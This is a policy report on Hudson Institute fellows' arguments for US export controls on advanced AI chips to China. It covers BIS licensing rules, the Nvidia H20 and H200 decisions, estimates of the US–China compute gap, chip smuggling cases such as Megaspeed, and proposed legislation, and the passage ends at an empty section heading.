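# The Hudson Institute on semiconductor export controls and the chip race with China

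## How US chip controls work and who at Hudson writes about them

The Hudson Institute is a conservative think tank in Washington, DC, that works mainly on defence and foreign policy. Several of its fellows argue that the United States should deny China advanced semiconductors, or chips, and the machines that make them. They have argued this since October 2022, when the US government first restricted sales of America's most powerful AI chips to China. Companies train and run AI models on thousands of these chips at a time, so a country that can neither buy nor make them has less computing power for AI, including military uses. The US restricts sales through export controls, which are rules that forbid sending a product or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

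### The institute and its fellows

Herman Kahn and Max Singer founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 at Croton-on-Hudson, New York, according to its *2019 Annual Report*. In 2024, Hudson devoted 64% of its spending to national security and received 15% of its $32.9 million in revenue from corporations. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists donors including the chip designer Qualcomm, the US arm of the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron, the defence firms Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Boeing and General Dynamics, and Taiwan's representative office in the United States. These donors do not all have the same interests in chip policy. Controls on chipmaking tools, for example, can cost Tokyo Electron sales in China. The donor list does not link any gift to specific research.

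David Feith has the most recent government experience of the fellows who write on chips. According to Hudson Institute's profile *David Feith*, he was senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council in the second Trump administration. He held that post in 2025, the year the administration first blocked and then allowed sales of an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In the first Trump administration he was a deputy assistant secretary of state for East Asia and the Pacific, and before that he wrote editorials for The Wall Street Journal in Hong Kong.

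Thomas Duesterberg, who was assistant secretary for international economic policy at the Commerce Department under George H. W. Bush, writes about chips as part of a longer trade dispute over Chinese subsidies and market access. He also led a manufacturers' research association from 1999 to 2011, according to Hudson Institute's profile *Thomas J. Duesterberg*. Nadia Schadlow was deputy national security advisor for strategy and led the drafting of the 2017 National Security Strategy. Hudson's profile *Nadia Schadlow* lists weak points in US supply chains among her main subjects. Bryan Clark directs Hudson's centre on defence concepts and technology, and Miles Yu directs its China Center. Jason Hsu worked on defence, technology and trade as a member of Taiwan's parliament.

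People move between the institute and the government in both directions. In the opening letter of Hudson Institute's *Annual Report 2025*, its chair and its president write that several colleagues had taken posts in the State Department, the National Security Council and the Department of War. The fellows still write in their own names. In *Countering China's Trade and Investment Agenda*, his testimony to a House trade subcommittee, Duesterberg (2023) said that the views were "mine alone" and did not represent Hudson. An argument by Feith or Schadlow is likewise not institute policy.

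### From a chip to a licence

BIS sets performance thresholds and controls any chip that reaches them. The October 2022 rule covered chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

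The seller of such a chip must then apply to BIS for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on BIS's review policy for the destination. The policy may be a "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse by default, or case-by-case review, under which they weigh each application on its facts. Even a restrictive policy leaves BIS enough discretion to loosen or tighten a control considerably without changing the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites reports that BIS licensed more than $100 billion of exports to the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC in the six months from November 2020, when both were already under special restrictions. BIS's guidance for Huawei at the time restricted 5G technology but not 4G.

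The Entity List restricts sales by buyer rather than by product. BIS names foreign organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and sellers then need a licence to send them controlled goods, including many that other Chinese customers can buy without one. The weakness is that a listing covers only the organisations it names. BIS wrote a rule to extend the restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended it in November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency extended it.

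Neither tool would achieve much if it stopped at the US border, because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US controls to goods made abroad if the manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment. After BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, a Taiwanese factory using American machines needed a US licence to make chips for the company. The agency widened the rule to advanced computing chips in October 2022 and to chipmaking tools in December 2024.

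The US restricts chipmaking tools because a ban on chips alone would leave China free to make its own. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from another Washington think tank, describes the 2022 rules as three layers: chips, the software and machines needed to design and make them, and the components needed to build those machines. Despite these rules, in September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond the 14/16-nanometre limit BIS had set for Chinese factories. SMIC had no access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing chip patterns, so it used older deep ultraviolet machines and built up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. The Dutch government had agreed that year to restrict the better deep ultraviolet machines, and in December 2024 BIS added controls on equipment for the multiple-exposure technique.

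BIS also controls what people do. Since October 2022, "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and American companies) have needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even with foreign equipment. But a company could still build a machine in an overseas plant and legally sell it to an advanced Chinese factory, provided no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools in 2024 to close this gap, but exempted countries whose own controls matched the American ones.

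### The rules since October 2022

The main changes, the earlier ones from the Congressional Research Service timeline, run as follows.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China, with limits on chipmaking tools and US persons |
| October 2023 | New thresholds; licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools; 140 additions to the Entity List |
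| January–May 2025 | BIS issues, then rescinds, the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stops sales to China |
| July–August 2025 | The administration allows the H20 again, in return for 15% of the proceeds |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review |
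| November 2026 | BIS tightens rules on overseas data centres; Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200 to China |

### The H20, a chip built to fit under the line

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, having already adapted earlier chips to the limits in US export rules. The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, which covered Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power but avoided the licence requirement by slowing the interconnect to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

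In October 2023, BIS dropped interconnect speed from the test, which manufacturers could too easily adjust or understate, and added "performance density", a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 could now need a licence if its performance density was high enough. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the new thresholds, she would "control it the very next day."

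Nvidia announced the H20 the following month. It is an H100 with fewer working cores on a chip of much the same size, which lowers both total performance and performance density. Nvidia kept the fast memory because the thresholds did not measure memory. Fast memory matters because a processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly, a problem engineers call the memory wall, and running a finished AI model (known as inference) depends heavily on memory speed. In December 2024 BIS banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the kind the H20 carries, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 itself.

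The control that Raimondo had said would come the "very next day" took about seventeen months. The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, then reversed itself in July. By August the terms included the 15% payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the chip after Washington had cleared it.

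### The H200 rule and what came of it

The H200 is more powerful than the H20, but Nvidia did not have to redesign it because BIS changed its review policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second when the buyer is in China or Macau. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the level at which the 2022 rule began restricting chips. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify, while more powerful chips stay under the presumption of denial. Hudson fellows have taken a side in the separate dispute over whether selling either the H20 or the H200 was wise.

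To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

- the chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers;
- total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, so that prohibited organisations cannot use the chips remotely;
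- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment.

The 50% cap limits sales to China to half of American sales, not half of total sales. If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to American users, it may ship up to 500,000 to China, which is a third of the combined volume. Exporters may count either units or total computing performance, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

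Only direct exports from the United States qualify. A sale to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent still faces a presumption of denial, as does a shipment to China from a third country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip has to enter the United States before it can go to China, and the administration put a 25% tariff on that import. The government thus takes its share as an import duty, which looks like a way to avoid the objections to the H20 payment.

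BIS then licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. These figures come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the US Department of War designates as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

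Deliveries lagged behind approvals. The committee's records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", and Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported the first shipments only in late August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped, but did not say why or whether they would resume. Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. According to the Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong without Chinese approval, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

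The latest change to the rules concerns chips that Chinese companies use outside China. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for the licences it already required for exports to firms headquartered in China, wherever those firms operate. On 16 November it issued a 132-page rule, which took effect three days later. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that exporters now also need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Chip exporters and data centres must also check whether anyone in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain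 the new licences.

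## The case for denying China advanced chips

David Feith argued in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his 11 June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that computing power will probably decide the AI contest between the United States and China. He granted that China has excellent engineers, abundant energy and a government willing to spend. But companies need vast numbers of advanced chips to train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, and China's chips are scarcer and weaker than America's. Feith attributed much of that gap to US and allied export controls. He wanted Congress to tighten them because he thought the Commerce Department had let them weaken.

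He worries more that governments could use AI against particular people. He said individually targeted warfare began on the first night of Israel's 2025 war with Iran, when Israel struck dozens of military and nuclear leaders. He also warned that Beijing could use AI to track and coerce individuals, then export the system to other governments.

In his late 2026 essay *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, rejects the idea of a race. He sees no finish line, only companies gaining and losing ground as they have in computing for decades. He regards AI as an information system with mostly civilian uses and argues that faster chips do not give their owner military or political dominance. He asks whether America's huge lead in digital technology defeated Iran. Production figures cannot settle this disagreement, but they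 can test the claim that China has far less compute.

### The size of the compute gap

Feith told the senators that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. He cited Chris McGuire's December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*. McGuire put the ratio at about five, measured by total processing performance, and took the 17 from the two companies' published plans for late 2027. The research group Epoch AI later compared Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950 and found a ratio of 6.75. It expects about 17.5 next year, but it also relies on the companies' roadmaps, so its forecast is weaker confirmation of McGuire's than an independent estimate would be. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, report that Huawei announced a faster schedule in September,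 but they still think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

These ratios compare advertised speeds. The real gap in training is probably wider, since Nvidia's software gets more out of its chips. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs only 60% as well as Nvidia's 2022 H100. The gap may be narrower for running finished models, because memory speed matters more there. Epoch AI guesses that the better version of the Ascend 950 will cost about $20,000, half the price of a B300. It would also have half the memory bandwidth, so both chips would offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

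Total compute also depends on how many chips each side makes. Feith relied on production estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) measures production in B300-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one B300, and estimates 2026 production at 6.89 million units for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. Huawei would thus make 0.9% to 2.3% as much as the United States, which Feith rounded to 1–2%.

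The US figure covers chips that American companies design, and TSMC makes the great majority of them in Taiwan. IFP assumed that the stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during 2026. It then scaled up the result to include Google, Amazon and others, using Nvidia's 63% share of a TSMC packaging process that nearly all American AI chips need. The low estimate for Huawei comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis and the high one from Bloomberg. Neither includes chips from other Chinese designers, which IFP thinks add about 50% more. Analysts mostly modelled what Chinese factories could make, and nobody had direct proof that those factories were making Huawei's AI chips in volume. Every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip by October 2025 found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

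These estimates were more than seven months old when Feith used them, and Huawei has since done better than they implied. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. At IFP's conversion rate, that is about 232,000 B300-equivalents, 45% above the top of IFP's range. But Nvidia's output has grown too, to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's is still less than 4% of Nvidia's alone. If Nvidia still accounts for 63% of American output, Huawei's output is about 2.4% of the US total, barely outside the range Feith gave.

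McGuire tested what would follow if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and called that assumption very aggressive. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. Forecasters have underestimated Huawei's output but were not far wrong about its share. Some of that output will be hard to repeat because about a third of the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in.

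Satellite images give a partly independent check. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted its cooling units to estimate how much power it could use, and inferred which chips it held from Huawei's estimated sales. They estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. In a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. These findings don't establish the ratio between the two countries' total computing power, but they make it unlikely that China has a hidden data centre as large as Colossus 2.

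China has much more compute than its factories have produced, because its companies bought Nvidia chips before the controls and have smuggled in others since. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts total US capacity at roughly seven times China's. In an IFP scenario with no exports or smuggling, American companies would acquire 31 times as much new compute as Chinese ones in 2026. If smugglers diverted 4% of American chips, China would receive 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than IFP expected all Chinese designers to produce, and the ratio would fall to about 12.

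Wang also estimates that American AI labs are only six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, despite a sevenfold advantage in compute. That counts against the view that compute decides the contest, but a short lead could still matter a great deal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, at the centre of the debate over controls. If that process takes hold, the side with more compute might extend a lead of months into a much longer one. Feith relied on the simpler argument that frontier AI benefits from scale.

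Chinese companies have meanwhile found good uses for weaker chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December DeepSeek published the production code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. In live traffic with inputs averaging 98,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), the system typically began its answer in 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) in 科技日报, China's state science newspaper. So Huawei's chips can serve a large commercial model at good speed.

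Running a model is easier to adapt to particular hardware than training one. But Zhong Xinlong, a researcher, told the newspaper that moving this work to Chinese chips could free better chips for developing the next frontier models. It is still unclear whether Chinese companies can train such models on domestic chips alone. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible.

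### Have the controls worked?

Feith argues that export controls work, especially where they target choke points, the steps in the supply chain that very few companies can perform. His best example is EUV lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Washington has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep them out of China. Epoch AI expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade, while TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area.

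The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025) agrees with Feith on this point, even though it argues that broad bans on chip exports are hastening China's rise. It praises the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced chipmaking tools, especially EUV, and considers this far more effective than blanket restrictions on chips. It expects China to find ways around some of the barriers in time. The EUV claim is about as well supported as any in the debate, since engineers understand how the lack of these machines holds SMIC back, and ITIF, a prominent critic of broad chip bans, accepts that it does.

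Feith's other evidence is weaker. Chinese executives complain of chip shortages, their government complains about the controls, and brokers go to great lengths to smuggle chips. He reads all this as "signs of a policy that is biting". Chinese companies clearly want more American chips than they can get, but chips are scarce elsewhere too. McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with demand in the United States. The complaints do not show how much of the shortage the controls cause, or how much further Chinese AI would have got without them.

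In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report, Charles Wessner (2026) accepts that controls can delay China but denies that they can secure lasting American leadership. He recommends pairing targeted restrictions with sustained investment in US innovation. Feith also told the senators that controls are no substitute for innovation, so the two differ mainly over how much a delay is worth. Mueller is more sceptical. He thinks choke points on compute cannot work unless the government controls ever more of the digital economy. Since 2022, BIS has extended its controls from chips to memory, more tools and overseas data centres, which gives his view some support.

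### Chinese self-sufficiency

Many critics argue that a country that cannot buy chips will learn to make them. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's "whole-of-nation effort" to do without Western chip technology, and cites Huawei, which lost its access in 2019, as proof that controls will not stop Chinese innovation in the long run. According to Tech Policy Press, Chinese companies that once preferred American chips increasingly design their products for Chinese ones. Mueller accepts that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway, citing the $47 billion chip fund it launched in May 2024, but argues that the controls help Beijing achieve it by cutting off commercial companies that had been willing customers of American suppliers.

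Feith replies that China became dominant or self-sufficient in high-speed rail, solar power, batteries, electric vehicles, shipbuilding, drones and telecoms without comparable US controls. Its drive for self-reliance in chips also predates the controls. In his view, the controls deny China time, tools and know-how, and relaxing them "would not prevent Chinese indigenization – it would subsidize it."

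This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but a weaker one to Mueller, who is talking about companies. A government can want self-sufficiency for decades while its companies keep buying the better foreign product. Nobody can observe how much Alibaba or Tencent would have bought from Huawei if Nvidia's chips had stayed freely available.

Huawei's AI chip sales are now limited by supply, not demand. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September the company put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet Chinese demand. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck, and estimates that with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei already sells everything it makes, extra customers cannot increase its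 output this year. But they can pay for future factories, and they give programmers a reason to write software for its chips, as DeepSeek's programmers have done.

The effect critics predict, if it is real, should therefore take years to appear. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, largely because SMIC will lack advanced lithography machines. If that is right, the controls on those machines would hold Huawei back this decade even if the ban on chips sends it more business.

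### Market share in China

Supporters of chip sales often judge the policy by how much of the Chinese market American companies keep. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that selling there helps preserve US leadership in AI. Mueller adds that American technology companies can invest so heavily because they lead markets around the world. He recalls that in the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption software as a weapon, but gave up under pressure from business and civil society. American companies now lead in several of the resulting products. He also suspects that some companies lobbying for chip controls mainly want protection from foreign competitors.

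Feith thinks share of the Chinese chip market is the wrong measure. He wants American chips, cloud services, models and applications to win in the rest of the world. He argues that selling more chips to China could hurt that aim, because Chinese companies would use them to train better models, build stronger cloud services and sell both to third countries.

American chipmakers are losing ground inside China. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported in *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* that Huawei was on course to take the largest share of the Chinese AI chip market. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion.

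The evidence from outside China favours Feith for now. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of a large AI data centre abroad that a Chinese company both owned and ran, and American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Huawei's decision to keep its chips in China is consistent with this, although it may expand abroad once it has chips to spare. Nobody can measure what American companies would have invented with the lost Chinese revenue.

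### Selling the H20 and the H200

Feith approved of the 2025 decision to block the H20, citing the chip's fast memory. He criticised the administration for allowing the H20 again three months later and then clearing the H200, which he described as "far beyond anything China can produce at scale".

Advocates of selling the H200 to China expect Nvidia to take customers from Huawei and so slow its development. IFP expects the chips to add to China's supply rather than replace Huawei's chips, because Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand and Beijing will reserve part of the market for it whatever Washington does. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

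The administration did not go that far. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could permit up to one million chips, and by May BIS had licensed about 879,000. An H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100, so if most of the licensed chips were H200s, delivering all of them would have given China about as much new compute as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

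But Beijing held up most of them. This surprised some supporters of the controls. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP had expected such restrictions to end soon or shrink. Feith had been more cautious in June. He thought some officials might want to force Chinese labs to rely on Huawei, while others were holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or already getting better chips by other routes.

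If Beijing is protecting Huawei, its officials seem to agree with the American sellers that Nvidia's chips would hold Huawei back. But as Feith argues, a government that rejects the chips will build up its own industry whether or not Washington offers them. Most of the licensed chips went undelivered, so 2026 offered no real test of what large sales would do.

### Who controls a chip's language

The choke points in Feith's testimony mostly concern how companies make chips. He adds one about chip design in *China Presses a Weakness in America's Tech Policy*, a summer 2026 Wall Street Journal article written with Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. They argue that policymakers have concentrated on factories, lithography, packaging and minerals, and have barely considered the instruction set architecture.

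An instruction set is the list of basic operations a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or moving data, each with its own code. Programmers' tools translate software into these codes, so a program prepared for one instruction set will not run directly on a chip that uses another. Two instruction sets, x86 and Arm, have dominated mainstream computing for more than two decades. Most personal computers and servers run on x86 chips, which almost no companies except Intel and AMD make. Arm, which dominates smartphones and is spreading to cars, defence systems and AI, has licensed its technology widely to other chip designers.

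A company that wants to avoid proprietary instruction sets can use an open one such as RISC-V, which doesn't require buying a licence. Export controls, which let BIS refuse permission to ship machines, are poorly suited to stopping this because the standard is already published and engineers anywhere can read it.

The article is also slightly at odds with Feith's view of the Chinese market. An instruction set gives its owner influence because so many people write software for it, and China has a large share of the world's programmers and device makers. General-purpose processors are different products from the AI chips he wants to withhold, so he can consistently hold both positions. But if Chinese developers abandon American chips and the software that goes with them, as Tech Policy Press reports they have begun to do, Washington will have less control over the instruction sets that chips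 use.

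## Where the controls leak and how Hudson fellows would close the gaps

On 11 April 2024, David Feith discussed semiconductor policy at a Hudson event with Roslyn Layton, founder of the advocacy group China Tech Threat. Hudson Institute's *Chips and the China Threat* (2024) describes their subject as "America's strong rules but leaky enforcement". Hudson listed Feith as a former State Department official, not a fellow. His complaint about enforcement dates from Joe Biden's presidency, before the policy changes of 2025.

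By June 2026 Feith had a longer and more specific list. He told the Senate Banking Committee how American technology still reaches China and asked Congress to pass six bills. Five address those leaks, and the sixth, the Chip EQUIP Act, concerns the machines in subsidised American fabs. On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three of the bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

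| Gap | What Feith supports | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Chip Security Act | Leaders have agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Chipmaking tools from allies | MATCH Act | Same, with softer rules on servicing |
| Chip sales approved without Congress | AI Overwatch Act | Same, with added language on remote access |
| Renting chips through the cloud | Remote Access Security Act | Not one of the three; a November BIS rule covers much of the gap |
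| Copying American AI models | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Not one of the three |
| Purchases by foreign subsidiaries | An inquiry into past sales | The November rule requires licences |
| Orders placed with outside fabs | Oversight of BIS | The November rule tightens the checks |
| Unlisted affiliates and a slow Entity List | More listings and oversight of BIS | BIS listed Megaspeed in November |

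### Smuggling

Feith, citing Epoch AI, told the senators that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate was about 660,000, or a third of China's total compute. That equals three-quarters of the computing power Epoch AI expects from all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026.

The range is wide because nobody can count most of this trade. Researchers work from indirect evidence, such as court cases and sales that don't match any known data centre, and then guess how much they have missed. The high figure is about 2.4 times the median, which is about 2.3 times the low figure. Estimates often spread this way when they come from multiplying several uncertain numbers.

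The estimate that a third of China's compute was smuggled is just as uncertain. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of the total, China has about two million, of which 1.3 million came by other routes. If we hold that 1.3 million fixed, the smuggled share could range from 18% to 55%. Smuggling matters even at the low end, but nobody can say with confidence that it is China's main source of compute.

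In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, a server maker and one of Nvidia's largest customers. They allege a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith said it would be the largest export-control case in US history. He also cited a Reuters report that Super Micro's buyers included two Chinese universities with close ties to the Chinese military, both already on the Entity List.

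The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. A seller could then notice if a server sold to a Malaysian data centre started reporting a location in China. Chips that are not switched on cannot report their location, so inspectors would still have to count stock. Nvidia has already started something similar. On 30 November it said that "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

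### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell a smuggler from an ordinary customer. In October 2023 BIS began requiring licences for AI chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. McGuire (2026) describes what followed in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on New York Times reporting. About three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, to a new Singapore entity. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

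Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Sellers didn't apply for licences because on paper Megaspeed was a Singapore company.

Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, puts Megaspeed's reported purchases of Nvidia hardware at about $4.8 billion. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, that would be about 120,000 chips. Commerce officials who inspected a Malaysian site in 2024 reportedly found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it is cooperating with US inspectors and has hired an American law firm to review its chip inventory. Singapore's authorities are also investigating.

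Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because US controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Feith did not mention this gap in June.

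Feith cited Bloomberg's December 2025 investigation of Megaspeed when he complained that the Commerce Department had made no new Entity List additions in response to credible reports of smuggling in Southeast Asia. BIS added Megaspeed to the list in November 2026. McGuire said the listing "has ZERO effect" because BIS had left out the key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026).

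On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. But senators could not get him to say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which McGuire considers the most important question. The hearing therefore confirmed that smuggling happens but did not narrow Epoch AI's range.

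Senators directed some of their criticism at the government. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had put national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he fails to appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

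### Foreign subsidiaries and the AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies may have bought many advanced chips abroad without breaking any rule. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms for AI chips. It would also have controlled the export of some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. BIS incorporated the existing restrictions on sales to Chinese firms outside China into the rule.

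In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. Feith agrees there were some good reasons for this, but he thinks BIS left a gap by not formally replacing the rule. A company in China still couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, while its subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could buy whole servers of them.

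When BIS reminded exporters on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence, Feith asked why the reminder was needed, since President Trump had repeatedly ruled out Blackwells for Chinese buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear after May 2025 which parts of the earlier guidance still applied. It also calls some of BIS's recent statements about the legality of past data-centre deals contestable. Feith wants Congress to find out what companies shipped, to whom, and what BIS had told them.

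The rules for future sales are clearer. The November 2026 rule formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier licence requirements. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the new requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries, but exporters must report those sales.

### Renting chips through the cloud

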